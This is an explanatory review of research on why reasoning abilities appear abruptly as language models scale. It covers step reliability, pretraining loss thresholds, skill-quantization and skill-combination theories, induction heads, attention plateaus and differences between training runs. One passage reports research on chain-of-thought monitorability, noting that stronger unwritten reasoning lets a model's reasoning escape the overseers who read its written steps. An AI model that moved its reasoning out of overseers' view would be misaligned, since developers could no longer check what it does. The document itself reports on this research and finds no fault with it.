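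The GSM8K scores give a rough idea of the reliability involved. If every problem took four steps, and a right answer required all four to be right, the published scores would imply these figures, in percent:

| Model and parameters | Reliability per step, from the chain-of-thought score | Reliability needed to match answer-only prompting |
|---|---|---|
| LaMDA, 420 million | 25 | 40 |
| LaMDA, 2 billion | 37 | 44 |
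| LaMDA, 8 billion | 36 | 42 |
| LaMDA, 68 billion | 54 | 49 |
| LaMDA, 137 billion | 61 | 50 |
| PaLM, 8 billion | 45 | 47 |
| PaLM, 62 billion | 74 | 56 |
| PaLM, 540 billion | 87 | 65 |

Between the smallest and largest LaMDA models, the implied reliability rises by 36 points and the level needed rises by only 10, so at some size reliability overtakes the level needed. A fairly gradual improvement in the steps can therefore explain both the harm to small models and the benefit to large ones, without a sudden jump. The theorems about depth can still be true, since written steps do let a small model do more sequential work, but it makes too many mistakes in those steps to benefit.

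The table is only a consistency check, since the quality of the steps is inferred from the final answers. Real problems vary in length, mistakes cluster, and a model sometimes reaches the right answer by bad reasoning. The calculation also assumes that a model never notices an error and goes back, though today's reasoning models often do.

### What makes a step reliable

It is still unclear why larger models write better steps. Each written step is itself a small problem that the model has to solve without writing anything further. To produce "23 − 20 = 3", it must pick the right two numbers, choose subtraction and get the result within a few passes through the network. Depth, capacity and training data could each affect how well a model does this, just as they could for the whole problem.

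Breaking up a problem helps only if every piece is small enough. When Pengmei and colleagues' network had to find the one item that met two conditions, it wrote the intermediate steps correctly in 93% of cases but gave the right answer in 1%. Presumably the final step was still too large. A step can also be correct without leading to the answer. *Chain of Thought Still Thinks Fast* cites work by Saparov and He in which language models reasoned greedily and struggled to explore more than one route to an answer.

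The chain-of-thought paper examined 45 GSM8K problems that PaLM got wrong at 62 billion parameters to see which mistakes disappeared at 540 billion. The larger model corrected 12 of the 18 solutions with a missing step, but only 6 of the 20 based on a misunderstanding of the problem. The sample is small, but it seems that much of the gain on these problems came from skipping fewer steps, and that understanding of the question improved more slowly.

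Fu and colleagues showed with their specialised models that training on reasoning can improve a model's steps without making it larger. In a more systematic comparison, described in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), OpenAI trained a family of models over a hundredfold range of pretraining computation, making them deeper and wider as computation increased. It then gave them all reinforcement learning on the same mathematics, science and coding tasks. A smaller model that reasoned at length could roughly match a larger one that reasoned briefly. This is consistent with the depth theorems, which suggest that extra written tokens can make up for missing layers. However, OpenAI trained each model only once and tested them on subjects close to their training. It also thinks smaller models may be less able to use a chain of thought effectively.

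OpenAI's flagship models provide similar evidence. In November 2026 the company published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models on a fixed set of its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss fell by only about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, have similar losses, and infers that nearly all of OpenAI's progress between them came from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. If so, written reasoning improved greatly while pretraining loss barely changed. However, the set of code is small, and OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens with GPT-4o, which may have distorted the comparison.

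### Reasoning without written steps

Large models also have more to gain from writing out their reasoning if their ability to reason without writing improves slowly. Ofir Press and colleagues (2023) measured how often a model knows two facts but fails to combine them in a direct answer. They called this the compositionality gap, and Yao and colleagues report that it did not shrink as models grew. Larger models knew more single facts but were no better at combining the ones they knew. A model can avoid this weakness by writing out the first fact. The finding is about factual questions, but if the same holds for word problems, it would help explain why the gain from chain of thought kept growing up to PaLM's full size.

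More recent models are better at reasoning without a written chain of thought. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026), a study from OpenAI, found that this ability closely tracks improvements in pretraining, rising as the base model's perplexity falls. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) treats perplexity and loss as equivalent measures. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) gathers further evidence of a strong correlation between perplexity and unwritten reasoning. These researchers were mainly worried about oversight, because developers read a model's written reasoning to check what it is doing and can't check reasoning that isn't written down.

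The finding matters for the crossover because every written step depends on this silent ability. A model that can do more in one go will make fewer mistakes in a step of a given size, or it can take bigger steps. Eight steps at 90% each succeed 43% of the time. If the model can merge them in pairs and stay at 90%, the four remaining steps succeed 66% of the time. Better pretraining is therefore a good candidate explanation for step reliability in models with no special training in reasoning, such as LaMDA and PaLM. The evidence is indirect because it comes from whole problems answered without written working, not from single steps. The explanation also does not settle what a model learns as its loss falls.

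As models get better at reasoning silently, their written steps also have to be more accurate to help. A model that could answer 90% of four-step problems directly would need to get each written step right more than 97% of the time for writing to improve its accuracy. The problems on which chain of thought helps should therefore get harder as models improve.

Pretraining affects silent reasoning, but Wang, Low and colleagues found that some changes of architecture improve it too. One candidate is the looped transformer, which runs text through the same layers more than once before it produces a token, and so adds sequential computation without adding parameters. Hashim relays a report in The Information, based on an anonymous source, that OpenAI used this technique in its Astra model. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, did not deny it, but said that the depth of Astra's computation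 was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Because loops let researchers increase depth while holding the number of parameters fixed, they can be used to separate two explanations of why reasoning emerges that could not be separated using the GPT-3 curves.

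## Falling pretraining loss and the accumulation of skills

Better pretraining seems to make a model's written steps more reliable, but it is hard to tell from a falling loss what the model has learned. Researchers have proposed several theories to explain why scores stay flat and then rise while the loss falls smoothly. They treat a model as a collection of skills that grows as its loss falls, and they assume that its abilities depend on its loss and that size matters only because larger models reach a lower loss.

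### Models of different sizes with the same loss

Du and colleagues tested this assumption by training more than 30 models from scratch. All the models used the same architecture, tokenizer and corpus, which was four parts English to one part Chinese. The three main models had 1.5 billion, 6 billion and 32 billion parameters and trained on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens each. The researchers tested a saved copy of each about every 43 billion tokens. The other 28 models had 300 million to 6 billion parameters and trained on 33 billion to 500 billion tokens.

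The tests covered trivia, common sense, reading comprehension, working out what a pronoun refers to, exam questions and word problems, each in English and Chinese. When Du and colleagues plotted the scores against loss, the points for models of different sizes fell on the same curve. A small model trained on a lot of text did about as well as a larger one that had reached the same loss with less text.

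On eight of the twelve tests, scores rose steadily from the start. The other four were MMLU, C-Eval (a set of exam questions in Chinese), GSM8K with chain of thought, and a Chinese translation of GSM8K. On these four tests, all three main models did no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve. At a loss of 2.2, a model typically gives the actual next token a probability of about 11%.

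A threshold in loss would produce a threshold in size. If the amount of training text is fixed, the loss L falls with the number of parameters N roughly as

L(N) = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α

where N₀ and α are constants and L∞ is the floor, the loss that would remain however large the model became. If an ability appears once the loss is below some value η, it appears in models with

N > N₀ · (η − L∞)^(−1/α)

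More training text lowers the loss at every model size, so smaller models can reach a loss below η. This fits the fact that size thresholds have fallen since 2022.

The four tests' shared threshold is striking, but the tests are not independent, since one is a translation of another and the two sets of exam questions are much alike. The change at 2.2 was also a bend in the curve, after which scores climbed gradually. Du and colleagues found that the published results of Meta's LLaMA models mostly fell on shared curves too, but those results can't be used to check the threshold because they covered only question answering and common sense, where scores improve from the start.

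Du and colleagues suspect that performance on the four tests improves only past a threshold because these tests are harder. The format can't be the reason, since performance on a reading comprehension test with much the same format as MMLU improved from the start. But a task's difficulty doesn't explain why a model makes no progress on it for so long.

### The bend on continuous scores

All-or-nothing scoring might have hidden progress, so Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics. The probability of the right option stayed at about 25% until the loss at which accuracy began to rise. The Brier score, which here adds up the squared errors on all four options (lower is better), improved earlier. But before the threshold it was never better than 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75, the score for giving every option 25%, so the models had become less confident in wrong answers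 without learning which answers were right.

So marking answers right or wrong did not create the bend on these exam questions. The result doesn't extend to GSM8K, which Du and colleagues scored only by exact match. On the exam questions, the probability of the right option starts at 25%, which suggests that they compared only the four listed options. Schaeffer and colleagues later found that this comparison hides much of the improvement in a model's probability of writing the right answer freely. The models may therefore have improved while their loss was still above 2.2, in ways that none of these scores could show.

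### Skills learned in order of frequency

Eric Michaud and colleagues (2023) showed how abrupt learning could add up to a smooth loss. In their quantization model, a network learns discrete skills, or quanta, and each one is either learned or not. Closing a quotation might be one skill and continuing a numbered list another. In the simplest version, predicting each token depends on one skill. The k-th most common skill is needed for a share of tokens

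p_k = k^(−(α+1)) / ζ(α+1)

where α is a positive constant, not necessarily the one in the earlier formula, and ζ(α+1) is the number that makes the shares add up to 1. The network learns the skills in order of frequency, because common skills reduce the average loss most. Suppose that the loss on a token is b before the network has learned the relevant skill and a afterwards. With the first n skills learned, the average loss is about

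L(n) = a + (b − a) · n^(−α) / (α · ζ(α+1))

If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to the size of the model, and this is a scaling law.

With α = 1, for instance, the most common skill accounts for 61% of tokens and the fiftieth most common for 0.024%. When the network learns the fiftieth skill, the loss on its tokens drops from b to a at once, but the gap between the average loss and its floor shrinks by only about 2%, so the drop would not stand out in the average.

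Michaud and colleagues tested this on small networks with 500 artificial subtasks. In each subtask, the network had to decide whether an odd number of three particular bits were 1, and some subtasks came up far more often than others. The average loss followed a power law as the networks grew, while the loss on each subtask stayed high and then dropped. Because they built the data out of separate subtasks, the result shows only that the mechanism can work.

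Michaud and colleagues also studied real language models from the Pythia family. The loss on some tokens fell sharply at a particular model size, while the loss on others fell gradually, perhaps because predicting them drew on several skills. To find the skills, they grouped tokens by how training on them would change the model's parameters. One group contained tokens that continued a numerical sequence. The frequencies of the groups roughly followed the kind of power law they expected, though they called this finding tentative. Nobody has an independent list of a language model's skills to compare the groups with. *From Approximation to Emergence* includes skill quantization among its solvable models of emergence, which are simple enough to work out mathematically but depend on strong assumptions.

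Under the quantization model, the curve has a flat part because a language model fails at a task that needs several skills until it has learned the rarest of them, even while its loss is falling. Gu and colleagues similarly explain capacity thresholds by proposing that a model first uses its parameters for whatever lowers the average loss most. But the order in which a model learns skills can't depend only on frequency. Carrying a digit is of little use to a model that can't yet add single digits, and the quantization model leaves out such dependencies.

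### From lower loss to combinations of skills

Sanjeev Arora and Anirudh Goyal (2023) instead started from the scaling law for loss and derived how good a model must be at skills and combinations of skills, without describing how the network learns them.

They imagine that each short piece of text is produced by picking a few skills at random from a long list and writing something that needs all of them. A passage might require arithmetic, knowledge of how objects fall and the ability to recognize sarcasm. They also assume that multiple-choice questions about a passage can test whether a model has understood it, and that the model's average error on these questions closely follows its excess loss, the loss above the floor L∞. As the excess loss falls, so does θ, the fraction of pieces that the model fails to understand.

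Arora and Goyal then define competence at a skill as the model's success rate on texts that require it. If all skills are equally common and the model fails on 10% of texts, its average failure rate over the skills is also 10%. At most a quarter of the skills can then have a failure rate above 40%, because otherwise the average would exceed 10%. Since the skills in each text are random, the failures can't easily be concentrated in a few skills. They use random graph theory to prove a much tighter limit on the share of skills with high failure rates.

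They then join m random pieces of text into one. The model fails on the joined text if it fails on any piece, which happens at most a fraction m · θ of the time. A larger model whose θ is m times smaller therefore fails on joined texts no more often than the earlier model failed on single pieces. By the same argument as before, the larger model is as competent at combinations of m skills as the earlier model was at single skills.

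The scaling law that Arora and Goyal used implies that ten times as many parameters and ten times as much training text roughly halve the excess loss. After one such increase, the model should handle pairs of skills as well as it used to handle single skills. After a second, it should handle groups of four equally well. The model can't have learned every combination from examples, because a list of 1,000 skills contains more than 8 trillion groups of five, and even a corpus of several trillion tokens could not include a passage for each.

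The theory predicts gradual improvement, but success rates multiply across skills, as they do across the tokens of a long sum. If a word problem needs four skills and the model applies each correctly with probability 0.5, independently of the others, it solves the problem 0.5⁴, or about 6%, of the time. At 0.9 per skill, it solves the problem about 66% of the time. A tester could predict this improvement by measuring the four skills separately, but would need to know which four to measure.

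Dingli Yu and colleagues (2023), including Arora and Goyal, tested the prediction about combinations. They asked chatbots to write a few sentences on a given topic that displayed several randomly chosen language skills, such as using a metaphor. GPT-4 did reasonably well with five skills, while smaller models generally struggled beyond two or three. This fits the theory, but GPT-4 differed from the other models in its training as well as its size. Combining rhetorical devices is also very different from solving a word problem.

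The two theories disagree about rare skills. In the quantization model, the loss can fall a long way while a rare skill remains completely unlearned. In Arora and Goyal's theory, nearly all skills improve together, because the theory assumes that texts mix skills at random. Du and colleagues' flat curves fit the quantization model better, since the language models improved steadily on eight tests while doing no better than chance on the other four. Real text also doesn't mix skills at random. Worked arithmetic appears mostly in textbooks and on homework sites, so a language model could fail on nearly all of it without much effect on its average loss. Arora and Goyal's result covers most skills but not all, and multi-step arithmetic may well be an exception.

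### Experiments on combining what a model knows

Maya Okawa and colleagues (2023) studied how skills combine in diffusion models, a type of network that generates images. They described simple objects by shape, colour and size, and left some combinations out of the training data. If a model had seen large red circles, large blue circles, large red triangles and small red circles, they could ask it for a small blue triangle.

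The network learned combinations that differed from a training example in one feature earlier than those that differed in two. Accuracy on a new combination depended on the product of the accuracies on its separate features, so it rose fairly suddenly even though the separate accuracies had risen more gradually. The researchers thus observed the multiplication from the four-skill example in a network they could check one feature at a time.

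Ekdeep Singh Lubana and colleagues (2024) found a mechanism that can produce a sharper threshold. They trained transformers on an artificial language in which an entity's type determines which properties it can have. To judge a pairing of entity and property it has never seen, a model has to work out which entities and properties belong together.

Suppose someone draws a line between an entity and a property whenever they occur together in the training text. At first the lines form many small, separate clusters. A model that has seen "the dog barked" and "the cat slept" has no grounds for connecting dogs with sleeping. As lines accumulate, the clusters merge, and at a certain point a single large one suddenly takes in a substantial share of the entities and properties. Physicists call this percolation. With E entities, K properties and random lines, it happens when the number of lines reaches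 about

√(E · K)

For 1,000 entities and 4,000 properties, the number of lines required is 2,000, the square root of the 4 million possible. Four times as many properties would double the number required. In the experiments, performance on some tasks rose abruptly during training, and the rise came later with more properties, roughly in line with this square root.

Percolation does not depend on strict scoring or on getting several things right at once. Each new combination adds only one line to the graph, but the range of combinations that a model could infer expands suddenly. However, the experiments concern thresholds in the amount of training, and word problems may not have this graph structure.

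Of these experiments, the one by Yin and Wang (2025) in *Are Transformers Able to Reason by Connecting Separated Knowledge in Training Data?* most closely resembles chain of thought. They created chains of letters in which each letter's value depends on the one before. For example, if B is A + 1 and C is B + 2, then A = 100 gives B = 101 and C = 103. The training data contained only short fragments of the chains, mixed with irrelevant letters that had random values. In the test, a small transformer had to write out a complete chain of up to 15 letters.

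Without a solved example in the prompt, the model almost never succeeded, because it lacked the order of the letters. When given the correct chain so far and the name of the next letter, it nearly always got the value right. A single example with different numbers supplied the order, and accuracy on whole chains rose sharply. Further examples did not improve the results and sometimes made them worse.

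Multiplying the success rates of the separate steps would have given the wrong prediction here, because the calculations were almost perfect but the complete answers were almost always wrong. Choosing the next step is a separate skill. The examples in a chain-of-thought prompt may help partly by showing which steps to take. Yin and Wang's model could copy the order of the steps exactly, but a new word problem usually needs a somewhat different plan from the ones in the prompt.

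The ability appeared only when the training fragments were at least about 0.3 times as long as the full chain, so three-letter fragments were enough for a chain of ten. It also required at least two layers and two attention heads, the parts of a layer that draw on information from earlier text. A single-layer network could not copy the order from the example. The 0.3 figure is approximate because it comes from a limited set of fragment and chain lengths, but the result shows that the same network can gain or lack an ability depending on how its training text is divided.

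### The same loss on different training data

Du and colleagues trained all their models on the same corpus. They warn that losses are not directly comparable when models are trained on different text or split it into tokens differently. A model with a larger vocabulary, for example, predicts longer pieces of text at a time, which tends to raise its loss per token. They suggest testing all models on one public set of text and adjusting for vocabulary size.

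That would make the numbers comparable, but models with equal losses could still have different abilities. *Small-Scale Experiments* cites Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2025) as showing that models with the same pretraining data and the same loss have the same abilities, even when they differ in size, architecture or tokenizer. *Small-Scale Experiments* calls this perplexity-capability correspondence and assumes that it holds, so it doesn't independently confirm the finding. Du and colleagues also cite a study by Shin and colleagues in which low perplexity did not always mean good in-context learning when the training corpus changed.

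The data may matter because, in the quantization model, networks learn more frequently needed skills first. With the same frequencies as before, a skill needed for 0.01% of tokens would be about the 78th that a network learned. If developers added text that raised its share to 0.1%, it would be about the 25th. A network about a third of the size could then learn it, even though that network's average loss might hardly change.

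The explanation based on data therefore remains possible. Training on code, worked solutions or other text that exercises the right skills could enable a smaller model to reason without making it noticeably better at predicting text in general. Du and colleagues could not have detected this effect because they trained all their models on the same mix of data. For the same reason, their loss threshold of 2.2 applies only to their own corpus and tokenizer.

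### Loss and ability in recent models

In November 2026, Pachocki gave prediction an even larger role, suggesting that most techniques in modern AI use an intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of text. Fu, Peng and Khot had taken a similar view of instruction tuning in 2022.

overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists some of OpenAI's figures. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and OpenAI expects more transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70. According to 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线*, Pachocki associates GPT-4's level with effective chain-of-thought reasoning, which led to OpenAI's later reasoning models.

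If the figures use natural logarithms, a fall from 0.91 to 0.76 means that the typical probability of the right token rose from 40% to 47%. How large an improvement this is depends on the floor, which nobody knows. With a floor of 0.6, the excess loss would have fallen by about half, from 0.31 to 0.16, and Arora and Goyal's theory would predict competence at combinations of twice as many skills. With a floor of 0.2, the excess loss would have fallen by only about a fifth. 杨 reports that Pachocki made the related point that small reductions close to the floor could bring very large gains.

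OpenAI's figures are weaker evidence of thresholds than Du and colleagues' experiment. OpenAI's models differed in training data, architecture and post-training as well as loss, and the company matched abilities to losses after the abilities had appeared. Don't Worry About the Vase quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's objection that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. Forecasting the next model's loss is therefore still far from enough to forecast its abilities.

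Loss also misses what happens after pretraining. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls it an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but points out that it does not depend on reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives the losses that Kaplan compared with a general index of ability:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability index |
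|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |

Of the two non-reasoning models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, the one with the lower loss scored 10 points higher, as one would expect if loss determined ability. But o1 and o3, which OpenAI trained to reason at length, had nearly the same loss as GPT-4o and scored 15.5 and 22 points higher. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet also had almost equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. A threshold in loss therefore can't fully explain why today's models reason well. This doesn't contradict Du and colleagues, who tested models straight after pretraining.

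Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated how much models improve without a fall in pretraining loss. Among reasoning models with published weights, ability at a given base-model perplexity rose 52% as fast as the ability of the best such models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). The result was similar whether perplexity was measured on code, web text or other pretraining data. Roughly half of the recent improvement in these models would therefore have happened without any fall in loss, though the proportion may differ for closed models such as OpenAI's.

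OpenAI's pretraining losses dropped suddenly in 2026, but two broad indexes of ability show no break at that point. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR, the research organisation that published Cotra and Denain's analysis, puts the fall at four to ten times the earlier rate, depending on how one fits the trend.

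The sudden drop may reflect the timing of OpenAI's projects rather than a threshold in what models can learn. The forum commenter gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of accumulated research all at once.

Three METR researchers have suggested, only as a possibility, why the indexes did not follow the loss. Models also differ in how well they use many output tokens, according to Techkoll's account of their note, and the indexes allow long outputs. Ability could therefore have kept rising before 2026 because models made better use of written reasoning, while their loss barely moved.

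## Abrupt learning of attention patterns and chance differences between runs

According to the quantization model, a network learns each skill all at once. In the cases researchers have worked out in small language models, much of what changes at that moment is in attention. An attention head gives a weight to each token it can draw on, and these weights, which add up to 1, are its attention pattern. Early in training they are nearly equal, so the head averages the text so far. To copy a name, it has to put nearly all the weight on one or two particular tokens.

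### Induction heads

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 transformers through training and gave the first well-studied case of this abrupt learning. Suppose a story mentions "Mrs Dursley" and later reaches "Mrs" again. An induction head finds the word that followed "Mrs" last time and makes it more probable as the next word. This normally takes two heads in different layers. The first adds to each word a record of the word before it, so "Dursley" is marked as following "Mrs". The second finds the word whose record matches the current word and copies it. The method works for any pair of tokens, even random ones.

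Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by comparing the loss on the 500th token of a passage with the loss on the 50th. In models with more than one layer, the difference grew abruptly from under 0.15 to about 0.4 between 2.5 billion and 5 billion tokens into training. A difference of 0.4 means that the typical probability of the right token is about 1.5 times as high at the 500th token as at the 50th. Induction heads formed in the same period. One-layer models, in which one head can't use another's output, showed no such increase.

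Two things that happen together may share a cause, so Olsson and colleagues also changed the architecture. They let each token's key, the label by which a head finds it, include information about the previous token, which the first head normally supplies. One-layer models then acquired in-context learning, and deeper models acquired it earlier than before. *Understanding AI from the Inside* explains that evidence from training is needed because removing a head from a finished model shows only that the model depends on it now. Olsson and colleagues also removed heads from finished models, and small models made only of attention layers lost almost all their in-context learning. Their evidence for large models is only correlational.

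How much induction heads matter also depends on what in-context learning means. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) tested 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters on tasks with ten solved examples in the prompt. Accuracy depended mainly on function vector heads, which encode the task that the examples demonstrate, rather than on induction heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads reduced accuracy about as little as removing random heads, provided the strongest function vector heads were kept. But many function vector heads had started as induction heads earlier in training. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that the simpler induction mechanism helps a model learn the more complex function vector mechanism.

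Induction heads show that an ability can appear when a circuit forms. But they can't be what LaMDA lacked at 8 billion parameters, since much smaller models form them, and at about the same point in training.

### Abrupt learning and grokking

This kind of abrupt learning differs from grokking, which Power and colleagues described in 2022. In grokking, a network first memorises its training examples, so its training loss is about as low as it will go, but it starts to get new examples right only much later. In abrupt learning, as Baherwani and colleagues point out, the training loss itself stays high and then drops. Grokking requires a gap between performance on training examples and on new ones, and pretraining leaves less room for such a gap because a model sees most of its text only once or a few times.

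Grokking may still matter for reasoning without written steps. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, describes an experiment in which Wang and colleagues (2024) trained transformers from scratch on artificial facts. They learned to combine facts without writing out steps only through grokking, as a generalising circuit gradually replaced a memorising one.

### Transplanting attention patterns

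Baherwani and colleagues also looked for what changed inside their small language models when the probability of a right answer jumped. They used Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million parameters. van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, had trained most of the ten versions of each size for studies of this kind. Each version has a different seed, which determines its initial parameters and the order of its training text. Each training step covers about 2 million tokens, and after step 1,000 the saved copies are 1,000 steps apart. A jump between one copy and the next could be spread over about 2 billion tokens of training.

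Each test was a single prompt. Besides repeating a sequence, the models had to complete a word that had appeared earlier, continue a numbered list, and identify an indirect object. The indirect-object prompt had the form "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". On these tests too, the probability of the right token jumped from one saved copy to the next. Probability is a continuous metric, so all-or-nothing scoring did not create these jumps.

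For each jump, Baherwani and colleagues then ran the prompt through the copy saved just after it and recorded every head's attention pattern. They ran the same prompt through the copy saved just before the jump, replacing one head's pattern at a time with the recorded one and leaving the parameters unchanged. They ranked the heads by how much this raised the probability of the right answer. Replacing the patterns of the top 16 heads together recovered most of the difference between the two copies.

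So the earlier copy could already use the right information if something else directed its attention there. In the repetition task, the model needed both a head that attended to the previous token and a head that attended to the token it had to copy. In the indirect-object task, a head that had given much of its weight to "John" moved most of it to "Mary".

There are two reasons for caution. Baherwani and colleagues chose the 16 heads by their effect on the same prompt they used to report the result, which probably makes the result look stronger than it is. Also, 16 heads are 4% of the 384 in the largest model but a third of the 48 in the 70-million-parameter model, so replacing their attention patterns is a substantial change to the smaller model.

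They also compared different prompts for the repetition task in the largest model. The sets of 16 heads overlapped by 23% on average, compared with about 5% for heads picked at random, so the prompts seem to share part of a mechanism. But the jump came at different times for different prompts, so a score averaged over many prompts can rise gradually even if the model suddenly learns to answer each one.

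The heads that make up a circuit can also change during training. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, followed three models that use about a billion parameters per token. The heads that performed induction when the ability first formed overlapped by only about a third with those that performed it at the end of training.

### Why some patterns take so long to find

Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, worked out the mathematics of a plateau in a very simple case. The model receives T tokens, each a list of d random numbers, and the answer depends on only one of the tokens. It must learn where to look and also what to do with what it finds there. Let w be its progress in learning what to do, and a the amount by which the attention score of the right token exceeds the others. Both start at zero, and early in training they change at the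 rates

dw/dt = (1 + a) / (T · √d)

da/dt = w / (T · √d)

At first, the model is slow to learn what to do with the right token because that token gets only 1/T of the attention. Attention hardly shifts either, because attending to the right token doesn't help until the model can use it. As w and a grow, each speeds up the other's growth, which produces a long plateau followed by rapid improvement.

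In this model, doubling the length of the text roughly doubles the plateau. If the relevant token appears B times in the text, the plateau is about 1/B as long. In a more realistic two-layer transformer, doubling the length made the plateau about 74% longer. The effect may be stronger for induction heads. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, found that the time until an induction head emerges grows with the square of the context length, though they studied a minimal task and a modified transformer.

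Patterns that involve several tokens at once can be much harder to learn. Baherwani and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on a parity task, in which the network receives 16 random bits and must produce 16 more. As in Michaud and colleagues' subtasks, each output is 1 if an odd number of three particular input bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. For example, if an output depends on positions 2, 7 and 11, and these contain 1, 1 and 0, the output is 0. The positions stay the same throughout training, but the network isn't told which they are.

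There are 560 ways to choose three positions out of 16, and finding two of the three correct positions doesn't help, because the third bit is equally likely to keep or flip the answer. A network with a partly correct attention pattern therefore does no better than chance. In the experiment, the loss stayed level for long stretches and dropped each time the network learned to compute one of the output bits. In the drop the researchers examined most closely, two attention heads moved to the correct positions together.

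The difficulty of the task depended on the number of input bits as well as on sparsity. With 8 input bits, the network could learn the task however many of them mattered. With 16, it had the most trouble when about half mattered. With 32, it learned almost nothing in 10,000 steps unless each output depended on one bit or on all of them. The number of possible patterns would explain this. There are 32 ways to choose one position out of 32 and one way to choose them all, but 601 million ways to choose 16.

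To check that attention was the obstacle, Baherwani and colleagues artificially raised the attention scores of the right positions. The network then learned much faster. In a version with 8 relevant bits out of 16, it had made almost no progress in 10,000 steps, but with this help it learned the task in fewer than 1,000. Gopalani and Hu (2025) had introduced this kind of intervention in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, where they also found that attention improves during the plateau, before the loss falls.

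A second task had a simple pattern but a longer context. Each cell in a row depended on three neighbouring cells in the row before, by a rule the model had to infer. With 512 cells per row, the model learned nothing in 10,000 steps. When the researchers raised the scores of the correct cells, the plateau lasted only about 100 steps, regardless of row length.

Adding attention heads helped on both tasks. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that each head searches for patterns independently, so having more heads makes it more likely that one will find the right pattern. This may partly explain why larger models tend to learn sooner. Adding layers helped on the second task but hurt on the parity task, where networks with 8 or 12 layers failed completely, so a bigger model is not necessarily better at finding a given pattern.

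### Runs that succeed and runs that fail

If learning depends on finding a pattern in time, two models that differ only in their random seed could end up with different abilities. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, with 200 seeds at each size, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the models fell into two groups, one that could handle the longer sums and one that mostly failed. As the networks got wider or deeper, the share of successful runs generally rose gradually, but the most common score jumped once successes outnumbered failures.

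Because large models are expensive, developers usually train only one at each size. Suppose that a run succeeds with probability 0.1 at a small size, 0.5 at a medium size and 0.9 at a large size. A graph with one run per size will show a single step if the small model fails and the large one succeeds, whatever the medium one does. The chance of this is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, and the step is equally likely to come before or after the medium size. The graph has a 10% chance of dropping somewhere and a 9% chance of being flat. With many runs at each size, the average success rates would be close to 10%, 50% and 90%, which is a steady rise instead of a step.

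Models still need a minimum size to learn a skill, even though chance affects which runs succeed. In the addition experiments, highly successful runs first appeared at three layers when the researchers varied the number of layers, and at two heads per layer when they varied the number of heads. Most runs at those sizes still failed. Zhao and colleagues therefore distinguish the size at which a model can learn a skill from the often much larger size at which it usually does. A graph with one run per size shows something closer to the larger size.

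The runs still fell into two groups when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous metric, the highest loss on any token of the answer. Averages across runs can also hide improvement. On a counting task, the successful runs kept improving as the networks got wider, but average accuracy fell and then rose again because the number of successful runs changed.

Their evidence from real language models is weaker. They took the 0.5-billion and 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models, reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random values, and trained the models from 80 seeds on news articles mixed with MMLU questions. When MMLU made up 10% of the text, some runs of the smaller model scored close to 0% and others 25% or more, while the larger model consistently scored around 25% or higher. Since guessing gives 25% on MMLU, the low-scoring and high-scoring runs differ mainly in whether the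 model had learned to answer in the right format.

The best evidence on word problems comes from *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024), by Madaan, Singh and colleagues. They trained ten models with 7 billion parameters on the same 210 billion tokens in the same order, changing only the initial parameters. On GSM8K the models averaged 4.1%, with a standard deviation of about 0.5 points. Chance alone would produce that much variation on a test of 1,319 questions, so there is no sign that the runs fall into two groups. But all ten models may have been too weak for a difference between runs to show, and nobody has repeated the experiment at a scale where some runs might solve many of the problems.

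Madaan and colleagues did see a jump on MMLU. Their ten smaller models were at chance when they had to pick a lettered option, but averaged 37.5% when the researchers compared the probabilities of the answers' full texts, so the models could evidently identify some correct answers by text but not by letter. A 13-billion-parameter model that trained for longer suddenly improved at picking letters after about 800 billion tokens, even on a continuous metric. Difficulty with letters may partly explain the flat part of the MMLU curves that Du and colleagues found, although scores on a reading test with a similar format improved from the start.

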